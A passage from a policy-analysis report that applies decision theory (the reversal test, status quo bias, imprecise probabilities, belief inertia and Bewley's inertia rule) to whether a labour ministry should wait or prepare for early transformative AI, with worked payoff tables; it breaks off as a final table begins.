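E(Wait) = *p* × (−100) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −100*p*

E(Prepare) = *p* × (−20) + (1 − *p*) × (−10) = −10 − 10*p*

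They are equal when 100*p* = 10 + 10*p*, so *p* = 1/9, or about 11%. Preparing saves 80 in Early and wastes 10 in Late, so it has the higher expected payoff unless Late is at least eight times as likely as Early.

Ord's timeline gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. With the single prior *p* = 0.2, waiting has an expected payoff of −20 and preparing has one of −12, so the ministry should prepare, even though it believes that AI will probably not arrive within five years. Waiting would be better only if the chance were below one in nine.

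Some people do have a probability that low. Davidson's central assumption puts *p* at a little over 1% if the only evidence considered is 70 years without AGI, and anyone who believed that figure should wait. So deciding to wait is not in itself a sign of bias.

The decision is harder for a ministry that cannot settle on one value of *p*. Suppose its advisers can say only that *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.5.

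| *p* | Expected payoff of Wait | Expected payoff of Prepare | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | −10.5 | Wait |
| 1/9 | −11.1 | −11.1 | Equal |
| 0.2 | −20 | −12 | Prepare |
| 0.5 | −50 | −15 | Prepare |

This range is also illustrative, and some of the forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 would probably go above it. It is a useful example because it contains the break-even point. The advisers' evidence therefore doesn't show which act has the higher expected payoff, so the ministry needs a further rule to choose.

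### The reversal test

A ministry in this position might wait because it has weighed the losses, or because it was already waiting. It can be hard to tell which, even for the ministry itself. In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a way to find out. They define *status quo bias* as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Psychologists have found this tendency in many experiments.

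They considered enhancing human intelligence, perhaps by genetic engineering. Even if the method were medically safe, as they assumed, nobody could predict its long-term effects on society, and someone who could might still not know whether those effects were good or bad on balance. People therefore have to rely partly on intuition, which can be biased.

Many people think that raising intelligence would make the world worse, but hardly anyone thinks that lowering it would make the world better. People who reject both changes must believe that the present level is a *local optimum*, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. This is possible but unlikely, because intelligence can take many values and very few of them are local optima. Under the *reversal test*, people who reject a change in both directions have to explain why neither would be an improvement. If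 they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord note that the US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It wondered whether lifespans had already grown too long, but said it would not want to shorten them and dropped the subject without explaining why the present length should be about right. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because parents should be open to the children they happen to get, may do better. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome a reduction.

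The test also applies easily to some questions of AI policy. An official who reviews the rules every five years, and thinks yearly reviews would be worse, can ask whether reviews every ten years would be better. If not, the official can ask why five years is the right interval.

People usually expect whoever proposes a change to justify it. The reversal test shifts the burden of proof to those who oppose the change, provided its supporters have given some reason for it (the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012). Opponents can often meet that burden, and Bostrom and Ord describe several ways to do so.

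One defence of the status quo is adaptation. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, because natural selection would have removed a bad one. This defence works only while conditions stay the same. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when food was scarce, but it harms people who have plenty of food. Likewise, years of trial and error are a weak defence of a government's rules for a technology that didn't exist for most of that time.

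Another is the cost of the transition. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American customary units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate such costs, which are paid once, while the benefits may be permanent. Still, they accept that the costs are sometimes decisive. For example, if everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and no obvious benefit would make up for it.

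Risk is the most relevant defence of the status quo here. Leaving things alone may be prudent if a change offers a small gain and might bring a large loss. But Bostrom and Ord point out that results can also be much better than anyone expected, and that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have listed plenty of dangers, but it could not have foreseen literature or music. Even extra caution about losses doesn't necessarily favour the status quo, because enhancing intelligence might also reduce risks, for example by helping people stop pandemics.

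This reply is right about the imbalance in what people can imagine, but it depends on comparing expected values. The ministry's advisers cannot make that comparison, because which option has the higher expected value depends on which probability in their range they use.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord have a second thought experiment, meant to deal with transition costs and risk together. A chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage, and surely people should use it.

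Years later the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident, because the therapy is permanent. It would be absurd for them to poison the water themselves to prevent this. Yet leaving the water alone has the same outcome as if people with clean water had chosen to enhance themselves. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the outcome is good in one case, there is a strong presumption that it would be good in the other.

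The general form is the *double reversal test*, which applies to someone who opposes moving a quantity in either direction. We imagine that a natural cause is about to move it, and ask whether we should intervene to cancel the movement. If so, we imagine that the cause is about to vanish, and ask whether we should undo the intervention. A person who would intervene but not undo it has reason to favour the same intervention even where no natural cause threatens. Anyone answering must already have weighed transition costs and risk, since the rise in intelligence would bring both. The test can also favour the status quo. We might well take a hormone to stop people from shrinking, and then stop taking it once the cause had gone, because there is nothing to gain from extra height.

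The story works because people's intelligence changes if they do nothing. They have to act to keep it at its present level when the chemical arrives, and they would have to act again to keep it there when the chemical leaves, but by then they no longer want to. Similarly, if AI arrives early, protection for people who lose their jobs will stay near its present level only if the labour ministry has already acted.

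### Is a preference for the status quo always a mistake?

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He uses "bias" for a tendency that may or may not be a mistake. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Book of Job, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children were as admirable in every way, Job would have reason to wish he had kept the first ones.

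On this view, someone who rejects both higher and lower intelligence can pass the reversal test without claiming that the present level is ideal. Either change might damage an existing way of life, which we have a reason to protect because it already exists. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons in favour of the change may be stronger. He also stresses that the test provides fallible evidence, since someone can have the bias and pass, or fail without having it.

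Cohen's principle seems plausible for families, languages and great paintings. It supports waiting for transformative AI less than one might expect, because the principle is to preserve valuable things, and keeping the current policy may not do that. Nebel accepts that maintaining the status quo would sometimes destroy something valuable that only a change could save.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than its inventors, Bostrom and Ord, recognised, and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord limit the test to continuous quantities and say its results are less definite for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

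That limit matters for the ministry because Wait and Prepare are separate acts, and neither has an obvious opposite. One could ask whether the ministry should dismantle its existing support system, but it may have excellent reasons to keep that system and none to build another. The reversal test also examines a person's judgement about a particular change, whereas the ministry needs to know whether a general rule for choosing under ambiguity inherently favours the status quo.

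### From judgements to rules

This report proposes the three tests below for examining such rules. Each test keeps a person's beliefs fixed, or changes them only in a stated way, to see whether the rule leads to a different choice. Two of the tests borrow from the mathematician John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares rules for choosing without probabilities by the formal conditions each one satisfies.

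One of his conditions, which is not among the three tests, concerns beliefs. It requires the choice to stay the same if someone splits a state into several states with the same payoffs. Maskin considers this the condition that best captures complete ignorance (*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, 1979). The principle of indifference violates it, because its probabilities depend on how someone divides up the future. Splitting Late into nine periods would lower *p* from one half to one tenth, and the ministry would switch from preparing to waiting.

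### Relabelling: does the choice follow the words "status quo"?

An imaginary neighbouring country has the same payoffs and advisers. Its last government approved the new support system but spent nothing on it, and work will begin next month unless somebody cancels it, so Prepare is the status quo option there. If the two ministries follow the same rule, do they make the same choice?

This comparison works only if the payoffs are the same. If cancelling a programme costs money or breaks a promise, the table should include that before anyone moves the label. Milnor had a similar condition, symmetry, under which the names of acts and states make no difference. The relabelling test uses only the part about acts. The names of Early and Late can't be swapped freely, because the advisers know something about how likely each is.

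The ministries have the same information about AI, so if they choose differently, nothing about AI explains the difference. Each may say it is keeping its current plan because nobody knows when AI will arrive. That uncertainty has led one ministry to prepare and the other to wait, so it can't be evidence that AI is far away.

Someone who rejects this test can say that moving the label changes something real. Nebel describes a common model in behavioural economics in which people rank options from a reference point, so a person may prefer whichever of two options they already have without contradicting themselves at any one time. If Cohen is right that having a thing gives us a reason to keep it, this preference can be reasonable. The economist Michael Mandler has also offered a practical defence, arguing that people who cannot rank all their options may need a policy of sticking with what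 they have, so that a series of individually acceptable swaps doesn't leave them with something worse than they could have had.

Cohen's argument applies only where there is something of value to protect. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, with everyone waking up fully used to it. Many people would see no reason to refuse just because Britain drives on the left now. An approved but unstarted programme is more like the side of the road than like Job's children. Where the existing arrangement does have value of its own, Nebel argues that preserving it can make the outcome better, in which case the ministry can include that value in the payoffs. Mandler's argument is harder to include in the payoffs, because it concerns a series of choices rather than the worth of any one option.

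### Background payoff: do unavoidable gains and losses change the choice?

If early AI also brought medical advances worth 100 to the country, whatever the ministry did, the value of each act would rise by 100 in Early and stay the same in Late.

| Act | Payoff in Early | Payoff in Late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare | 80 | −10 |

Preparing still saves 80 in Early and still wastes 10 in Late. For any background amount *k* in Early, the expected payoff of each act rises by *kp*, so the difference between them stays the same:

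E(Prepare) − E(Wait) = (−10 − 10*p* + *kp*) − (−100*p* + *kp*) = 90*p* − 10

The break-even point is therefore still 1/9, but waiting now has the same value in both states, like declining to bet in Ellsberg's game. Preparing now looks like the gamble, whereas waiting did in the original table.

The test is needed because people who expect AI to bring great benefits may feel freer to wait than people who expect disaster. If those benefits and disasters will happen whatever the ministry does, they have no bearing on what the new system would achieve. A ministry whose rule is sensitive to them could wait because the future looks bright, and then mistake its choice for a cautious response to ignorance.

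Milnor called the corresponding condition column linearity. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, say it has little intuitive appeal and replace it with a condition that serves the same purpose in their proof. Suppose the ministry's decision might never take effect, in which case the country's payoff would depend on when AI arrives but not on what the ministry chose. Their condition requires the ministry to rank its options as it would if the decision were certain to take effect. They call the risk that nobody can influence "inevitable risk".

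The best case for rejecting the test is in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known one-third chance of winning, than on black. If both bets also pay the same prize on yellow, the choice is between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, and many of the same people switch to black-or-yellow, which has a known two-thirds chance. The addition is identical for both bets, but it changes which one has known odds. Ellsberg reports that many otherwise reasonable people break the standard axioms in cases like this and, after thinking it over, still don't wish to obey them.

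A cautious minister could say the same about the medical advances. They have made the payoff from waiting certain, and that certainty may be worth having when the odds are unknown. Whether the test is fair depends on whether certainty about one's total payoff is valuable in itself. If it is, the minister has a reason to wait, but that reason comes from an aversion to ambiguity, not from evidence that AI will be late.

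### Evidence: could any sign of nearness change the choice?

Someone with a single prior of *p* = 0.05 waits. The odds of Early against Late are 1 to 19. Suppose that AI systems start to speed up AI research, and that seeing this by now was three times as likely under Early as under Late. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the odds become 3 to 19. The new *p* is 3/22, or about 14%, which is above the break-even point, so this person now prepares. Any evidence more than 19/8 (about 2.4) times as likely under Early as under Late would have been enough.

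Someone who starts with *p* = 0 can multiply the odds by any number and still have zero. Their conclusion about AI doesn't come from the evidence, because no evidence could have changed it. A decision rule can have the same effect, even for someone who admits that Early is possible, if it keeps them waiting whatever they learn. The ministry passes the evidence test if some observation it could make while there is still time to build the system would move it from Wait to Prepare. The time limit matters because a ministry that will act only on proof may not get it until millions of people apply for support in the same month.

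The test makes sense only when each act is better in some state. If preparing cost nothing and helped in both states, evidence about dates should make no difference. The test also applies in reverse, since a ministry that would keep preparing whatever it learned about delays would be just as closed to evidence.

Some people will object that it can be right to ignore forecasts. Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences and leave open the possibility that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. A government that refuses to suspend elections, however near AI seems, may be acting on a principle of this kind, which doesn't have to change with timelines. Others may worry about manipulation, because companies that profit from urgency produce some of the evidence. That is a good reason to discount those companies' claims and ask for stronger evidence from independent sources. It justifies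 a higher threshold for acting, but a ministry can still say what evidence would meet that threshold.

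## Using a set of probabilities, and what evidence can do to it

The labour ministry's advisers would say only that *p*, the chance of early AI, is between 0.05 and 0.5, so their credal set contains every prior in that range. An event's *lower probability* is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. Early has a lower probability of 0.05 and an upper probability of 0.5, so Late has a lower probability of 0.5 and an upper probability of 0.95.

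When new evidence comes in, the usual method is to update each prior in the set by Bayes' rule, and the results form the new set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion and revise it in the ordinary way. The committee as a whole believes only what all its members believe.

Suppose the ministry sees AI systems speeding up AI research, which the last section assumed was three times as likely under Early as under Late. A prior probability of 0.05 for Early rises to about 0.14, and a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.75. The whole set is now above the break-even point of 1/9, so the advisers agree that preparing has the higher expected payoff, although they still disagree about the probability of Early.

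### Why not use a single number?

Suppose you have tossed one coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads. You have never seen a second coin tossed, and it may be biased either way. People who use single probabilities will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. The philosopher James Joyce argues that this hides the difference between the *balance* of the evidence, meaning which way it points, and its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is. A set of probabilities can show the difference, with 0.5 for heads on the first coin and a range from 0 to 1 for heads on the second.

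Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference between the coins shows up when more evidence arrives. Seeing one more head hardly changes your view of the familiar coin but may change your view of the other one a lot. This is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that sets also represent disagreement better than averages do, and that one person can be as divided as a group. An average can imply an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances that investment in AI will continue and that governments will leave AI alone. One gives each event a chance of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3, but both think the events are independent. They therefore put the chance of both happening at 1/9 and 4/9, which averages 5/18. The averaged chance of each single event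 is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. Since 5/18 is more than 1/4, the average implies that each event makes the other more likely, which neither forecaster believes. Blending experts' timelines, as Ord suggests, can likewise introduce a connection between events that none of the experts believes in.

The statistician Peter Walley defended sets of probabilities, arguing that scanty evidence may not support any particular number. "There are limits to the power of reason," he wrote. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Elga still argues for single numbers in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, because he thinks sets lead to bad decisions.

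### Where would a set for AI come from?

The easiest source of a set of probabilities is disagreement among experts. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's answers about 2029, for example, give a range from 20% to at least 50%. But the ends of this range depend on whom one asks. Adding a firm sceptic would lower the bottom end even if the sceptic had no new evidence. The width of the range also doesn't measure ignorance, since two well-informed people who disagree can produce the same range as two people who are guessing.

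Models are another source of probabilities. Davidson's preferred settings, which count only the years without AGI, give a 0.5% to 2.9% chance of AGI in the next five years. However, a set of models covers only the possibilities that the modellers thought of. For example, the August models from Kokotajlo's group all gave less than 4% to the acceleration that the group inferred in November. A ministry that had taken its set of probabilities from those models would have had a narrow range and a false sense of agreement.

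A stricter approach is to start with every possible prior and remove only those that the evidence rules out. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, attributes this view to Joyce. Its attraction is that nobody has to decide which experts to trust. But evidence about AI makes many priors look implausible without strictly ruling them out, so the set may stay very wide.

*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) describes a proof by Walley that also leads to a very wide set. Suppose that people who know nothing should treat all possibilities alike, and that the probability they give an event shouldn't depend on how finely the alternatives are divided. No single probability can meet both demands, which is why the principle of indifference gave conflicting answers when the future was divided into years and into decades. The only coherent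 model that meets both gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible a probability range from 0 to 1.

A sensible set for AI would probably combine these sources. The ministry could start with the range of forecasters and models that have done reasonably well, then widen it to allow for surprises like the one in November. It would have to judge how far to widen it. Including everything has a serious drawback.

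### How a set gets stuck

If the ministry starts with a range of priors from 0 to 1 and sees the same evidence as before, a prior of *p* becomes 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*).

| Chance of Early before the evidence | Chance of Early after it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.017 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 |

Every prior strictly between 0 and 1 has risen, but the range hasn't changed. The priors at 0 and 1 cannot move, and for every value in between, a lower prior has risen to it. The prior now at 0.05, for example, started at 0.017. Leaving out 0 and 1 would make no difference, because the set would still contain priors arbitrarily close to them.

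Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one in ten is. Someone who starts with a range from 0 to 1 for "all green" will still have that range after drawing four billion green marbles in a row, with replacement. One marble of another colour would settle the matter by ruling out "all green". In the same way, only evidence that is impossible under one of the two states could shift the ministry's range, and the clearest such evidence of early AI is its arrival.

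Joyce accepts this result for cases of real ignorance. He says "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about how evidence should change one's beliefs, and a person who knows nothing has no such views. Walley also thought a range from 0 to 1 was the right description of complete ignorance, but he didn't expect it to be much use in practice.

### How far the problem spreads

Joyce's view may be right about a mysterious coin, but Vallinder argues that it makes nearly all our beliefs inert. People without any evidence have no grounds to exclude any prior, so they must start with all of them. Requiring beliefs to match known chances doesn't help, because the requirement applies only once people know the chance. Deferring to experts doesn't help either, because people must first become confident that someone is an expert, and that belief also starts with a range from 0 to 1. Vallinder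 concludes that the range for any claim will stay at 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically proves or refutes the claim.

He takes this as a decisive reason to reject the requirement that a set include everything the evidence allows, though it isn't a reason to reject sets altogether. A ministry that adopted the requirement couldn't learn anything from the superforecasters' track record, because its set would include priors under which past accuracy is no evidence about future accuracy.

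The obvious repair is to remove the extreme priors, but Vallinder proves that this can fail too. Suppose a set for a coin of unknown bias contains only priors that put the chance of heads on the first toss between 0.1 and 0.9. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes such priors with two numbers, a starting probability γ and a level of stubbornness λ. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

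(γλ + *h*)/(λ + *n*)

Suppose 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads. A prior with γ = 0.1 and λ = 10 moves from 0.1 to 0.496. A prior with the same γ but a λ of one million moves only to 0.1004. If the set has no upper limit on λ, some priors will still be close to 0.1, and others close to 0.9, after any number of tosses.

The ministry could have the same difficulty. Its advisers might agree that 0.05 is the lowest defensible chance of Early but disagree about whether faster AI research is evidence of it. If the set includes a prior in which Early has a probability of 0.05 and the faster research is equally likely under Early and Late, the lower end will stay at 0.05 or below. So the ministry needs to limit disagreement about what the evidence means as well as about the starting probability.

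### Ways to get it moving again

Rinard argues that a range from 0 to 1 is the wrong response to ignorance. If one urn contains a million marbles, all green except one, and the contents of another are a complete mystery, you should be more confident of drawing a green marble from the first, where the chance is 0.999999. So no prior in your set should put the chance of drawing green from the mystery urn that high. People who know nothing about something should be far from certain about it, and this is enough to exclude the most extreme priors.

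By the same reasoning, every prior should give Early a chance of more than one in a million, because anyone should be more confident that a single ticket will lose a million-ticket lottery than that transformative AI won't arrive within five years. Even this low floor makes a large difference if the advisers agree about what the evidence means. From one in a million, the odds would have to rise by a factor of about 125,000 to reach the break-even point, and eleven independent observations, each three times as likely under Early as under Late, would be enough.

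Rinard admits that any exact endpoint is arbitrary. She suggests treating a range as an incomplete description, which rules out the numbers outside it without claiming that every number inside it is a live option. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects that this won't satisfy people who want evidence alone to determine their beliefs, because evidence doesn't settle where the endpoint goes. That is true, but having an endpoint matters more to the ministry than exactly where it is. With a floor of one in ten thousand, the ministry would need seven such observations instead of eleven.

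In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) argues that rationality may require a set of priors as a whole to be able to respond to evidence, even if nothing is wrong with any particular prior in it. Similarly, a marching band can obey an order to spread out and fill a football field, though no single player can. On this view, a stuck set is irrational for the same reason as a closed mind. This seems right, but it doesn't tell the ministry which priors to remove.

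Bradley would remove the members of the set whose stubbornness, λ, is above some maximum. Suppose the set for the coin contains every starting probability between 0 and 1 but no λ above 10. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range has shrunk to between 0.495 and 0.505. The choice of maximum reflects how willing someone is to risk jumping to conclusions, and Bradley doubts that rationality requires everyone to choose the same one. He agrees that complete ignorance prevents learning but thinks we are almost never completely ignorant. With the coin, for instance, we at least know that the tosses are comparable.

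Another possible repair is to discard any prior that gave a low probability to what then happened. Vallinder points out that the result could then depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and that no priors might survive. Losing every prior could easily happen with AI. If the ministry's set had consisted of the August models from Kokotajlo's group, a 5% cut-off would have removed all of them in November.

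### An event that has never happened

Bradley's limit on stubbornness comes from a model that Walley (1996) introduced for problems such as predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag with unknown contents. Bernard (2006) gives its formula in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. If an event has occurred *a* times in *n* trials, its probability on the next trial ranges from *a*/(*n* + *s*) to (*a* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

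The number *s*, the maximum stubbornness, works like a number of extra trials that nobody saw. The lower end of the range is the probability if the event occurred in none of them, and the upper end is the probability if it occurred in all of them. *s* is also the number of real trials needed to halve the range's initial width. Bernard suggests setting *s* at 1 or 2. Before any trials the range is from 0 to 1, as complete ignorance seemed to require, but it narrows as trials accumulate. The range also doesn't depend on how finely someone divides up the other possible outcomes of a trial, so the model avoids one of the problems with the principle of indifference.

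Suppose each year since the Dartmouth conference counts as a trial and AGI as the event. After *N* years without AGI, the probability of AGI next year ranges from 0 to *s*/(*N* + *s*). With *N* = 70 and *s* = 2, the upper end is 2/72, or about 0.028, twice the figure from Laplace's rule.

The ministry needs a probability for five years, not one. With *s* = 2, the prior at the upper end gives the next five years the following chance of passing without AGI:

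70/72 × 71/73 × 72/74 × 73/75 × 74/76 = 0.872

The chance of arrival within five years therefore ranges from 0 to about 12.8%. The table compares this range with those for other values of *s*, treating AGI as transformative AI for simplicity.

| *s* | Range for next year | Range for the next five years | Which act has the higher expected payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.4% | 0 to 6.7% | Wait, on every prior |
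| 2 | 0 to 2.8% | 0 to 12.8% | The priors disagree |
| 10 | 0 to 12.5% | 0 to 47.8% | The priors disagree |

The two values of *s* that Bernard suggests give the ministry different answers, and there is reason to think both are too small for an event that has never happened. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that with *s* = 2 the model learns too fast when the count is zero and pulls the probabilities much too close to zero. The upper end of 0.028 is therefore not a safe limit on the probability of AGI next year.

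The lower end is zero for every value of *s* and will stay there until AGI arrives, so on the count alone there is always a prior that favours Wait. The count could never move the ministry from Wait to Prepare in time, because each further year without AGI lowers the upper end and leaves the lower end at zero. A ministry that was waiting and looked only at the count would therefore fail the evidence test.

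### Why other evidence should narrow the set

Walley's model assumes that the order of the trials doesn't matter. This is reasonable for marbles from a well-shaken bag, but not for years of research in a growing field. Like Davidson's method, the count also leaves out what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, the evidence that best distinguishes early from late arrival.

Updating Walley's set on this evidence would leave its lower end at zero, so the ministry has to use what else it knows when it chooses the priors. It could start with Davidson's range of 0.5% to 2.9% for the next five years, which excludes zero, and then add evidence about AI systems' abilities without counting it twice.

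One observation that is three times as likely under Early as under Late would raise the range to between 1.4% and 8.2%, and waiting would still be the better choice under every prior. Three independent observations of this strength would raise it to between 11.2% and 44%, just enough to make preparing the better choice under every prior. The observations must be independent, because three results that all came from one general acceleration, as Todd's probably did, would be much weaker evidence.

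The advisers could dispute the numbers in the example, but they would at least be disputing how strong particular evidence about AI is. If the range of probabilities started at zero, its lower end would stay at zero however strong the evidence was.

### When learning widens the set

New evidence can also widen a range. Suppose the advisers all put the chance of Early at 20%, and a leading AI company may soon stop publishing its research. Half of them think this would be a sign of a breakthrough, so they give it a 75% chance under Early and a 25% chance under Late. The others think it would mean the company had stalled and wanted to hide it, so they reverse the two figures.

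If the company stops publishing, the first group raises its probability of Early to 3/7, or about 43%, and the second lowers its probability to 1/13, or about 8%. If the company keeps publishing, the two results are reversed. Either way, a single figure of 20% becomes a range from 8% to 43%.

This is called *dilation*. Some philosophers think it shows a problem with using sets of probabilities, because the ministry knows in advance that its range will widen whatever it learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people who agree about a probability but disagree about what new evidence means would naturally reach different probabilities when they saw it, and none of them would be unreasonable. The advisers already disagreed about what the evidence would mean, but this didn't show while they all gave 20%.

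Dilation can still affect the decision. At 20%, every adviser favoured preparing. After the news, some favour preparing and others favour waiting, even though they don't all regard the news as a sign of late arrival. If the ministry treats this disagreement as a reason to wait, the news makes it less likely to prepare.

### A wide set does not favour waiting

A range from 0 to 1 for Early implies the same range for Late. The set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to early arrival and another that assigns probability 1 to late arrival, and ordinary evidence can't change either. Both ranges therefore stay at 0 to 1, and the set is neutral between Early and Late. Walley's range of 0 to 2.8% for next year is not neutral. It heavily favors later arrival because it takes into account 70 years without AGI.

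Suppose the ministry has the neutral set and a rule of keeping its current policy unless every prior favours a change. It will keep waiting whatever it learns about AI progress, short of proof. In the neighbouring country, where the current policy is to prepare, the same set and rule lead to preparing. The first ministry must therefore be waiting because its rule keeps the current policy when the priors disagree.

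## Requiring agreement among all priors, and keeping the status quo otherwise

The economist Bewley proposed the rule that kept both ministries where they were. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), he made Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity rigorous by dropping one assumption from the standard theory of choice and adding another.

He took out *completeness*, the assumption that for any two acts, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. In his theory, a person with a credal set prefers act *a* to act *b* only if

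E(*a*) > E(*b*) under every prior in the set

The labour ministry's gain from preparing rather than waiting is 90*p* − 10. Over the advisers' range of 0.05 to 0.5 for *p*, the gain ranges from −5.5 to +35, so the ministry prefers neither option.

Having no preference is different from finding two acts equally good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a small improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it may not settle the choice for someone who cannot compare the options. Suppose a charity offers to pay 1 of the 10 that preparing costs. A ministry that found the acts equally good would start building, but this ministry would still be undecided, because preparing would still be 4.5 worse than the alternative under the most sceptical prior.

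Bewley added the *inertia assumption*, which is that there is a status quo option and that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Under this assumption, a ministry that is waiting and a neighbour that is already preparing need very different reasons to change course.

| | Waiting is the status quo | Preparing is the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Choice while *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.5 | Wait | Prepare |
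| Evidence needed for a change | More than 2.4 times as likely under Early as under Late | More than 8 times as likely under Late as under Early |
| Bonus needed for a change | More than 5.5 | More than 35 |

This rule clearly fails the relabelling test. The set of priors isn't responsible, because the same set could support a rule that favours change. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the opposite way of using a set, in which one act counts as at least as good as another if it is at least as good under at least one prior. A rule based on this could change policy whenever at least one prior favoured a change. Under that rule, the waiting ministry would start building and its neighbour would cancel.

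Bewley's rule does better on the other two tests. Background gains and losses don't affect it, because it depends only on the difference between two acts under each prior. Provided the set of priors excludes zero, it also responds to evidence and to the size of the losses. If an unprepared ministry stood to lose more than 210 instead of 100, preparing would be better even under the prior of 0.05, so the ministry would prepare. If the set started at zero, no loss would be large enough to make the ministry prepare.

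### Why keep the status quo?

In the published version of his paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley gives three ways of making the inertia assumption precise and defends it as rational. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, explains two reasons for it.

One argument for inertia, close to Mandler's defence of sticking with what one has, is that it keeps a series of choices consistent. Suppose a ministry without inertia is preparing. It switches to waiting, which is allowed because the priors disagree about which is better. Later it switches back, but the contractor now charges 2 more, so the payoffs are −22 in Early and −12 in Late. This switch is also allowed, because the priors still disagree at the higher price. The ministry is now worse off in both states than if it had kept preparing.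 Inertia would have prevented the first switch.

That is a good reason not to keep changing one's mind, but a weaker reason to favour the act one starts with. A ministry could avoid the trap just as well by moving from waiting to preparing once and staying there, or by picking one prior from its set and using it every time.

The other reason is caution about making a change when you don't know whether it would make you better off. This seems right for a player who can avoid uncertainty by declining Ellsberg's bets, but the ministry's payoff is uncertain whether it waits or prepares. The expected payoff of waiting ranges from −5 to −50 across the set of priors, while that of preparing ranges only from −10.5 to −15, so an official who is uneasy about unknown odds should be more uneasy about waiting.

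Sometimes a default deserves respect because of who chose it. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) consider an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. Accepting the default may be wise if a well-meaning administrator set it to the most common choice, although people who copy each other can all end up making a bad choice. Similar reasoning could justify trusting a benefits system that experts designed for recessions. But if those experts never considered mass unemployment caused by AI, the ministry can infer very little from the fact that they built nothing for it.

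A more modest defence covers only the unanimity requirement. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, interpret agreement among all priors as meaning that one can convince other people the choice is right. They accept that the priors will not always agree, "yet decisions eventually have to be made", so they settle the remaining choices by comparing worst cases. On this reading, the ministry cannot convince every adviser that it should prepare, or that it should wait. Under inertia it waits anyway, because only preparing requires a convincing case.

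### Rules that leave several acts permissible

Some rules keep the set of priors but leave out inertia. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any act that has the highest expected payoff under at least one prior. Walley's rule, *maximality*, permits any act that no single rival beats under every prior. *Interval dominance* is the most lenient of the three, and rejects an act only if its highest expected payoff across the priors is below some rival's lowest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them on a choice among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Levi's rule permits three of the bets, Walley's permits four and interval dominance permits five.

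With only two acts, Levi's rule and Walley's always agree, and here both rules allow the ministry either to wait or to prepare. The rules can differ when there is a third act, so suppose the ministry could also build a small system that costs 6 and reduces the damage from early AI to 56.

| Act | Payoff in Early | Payoff in Late | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
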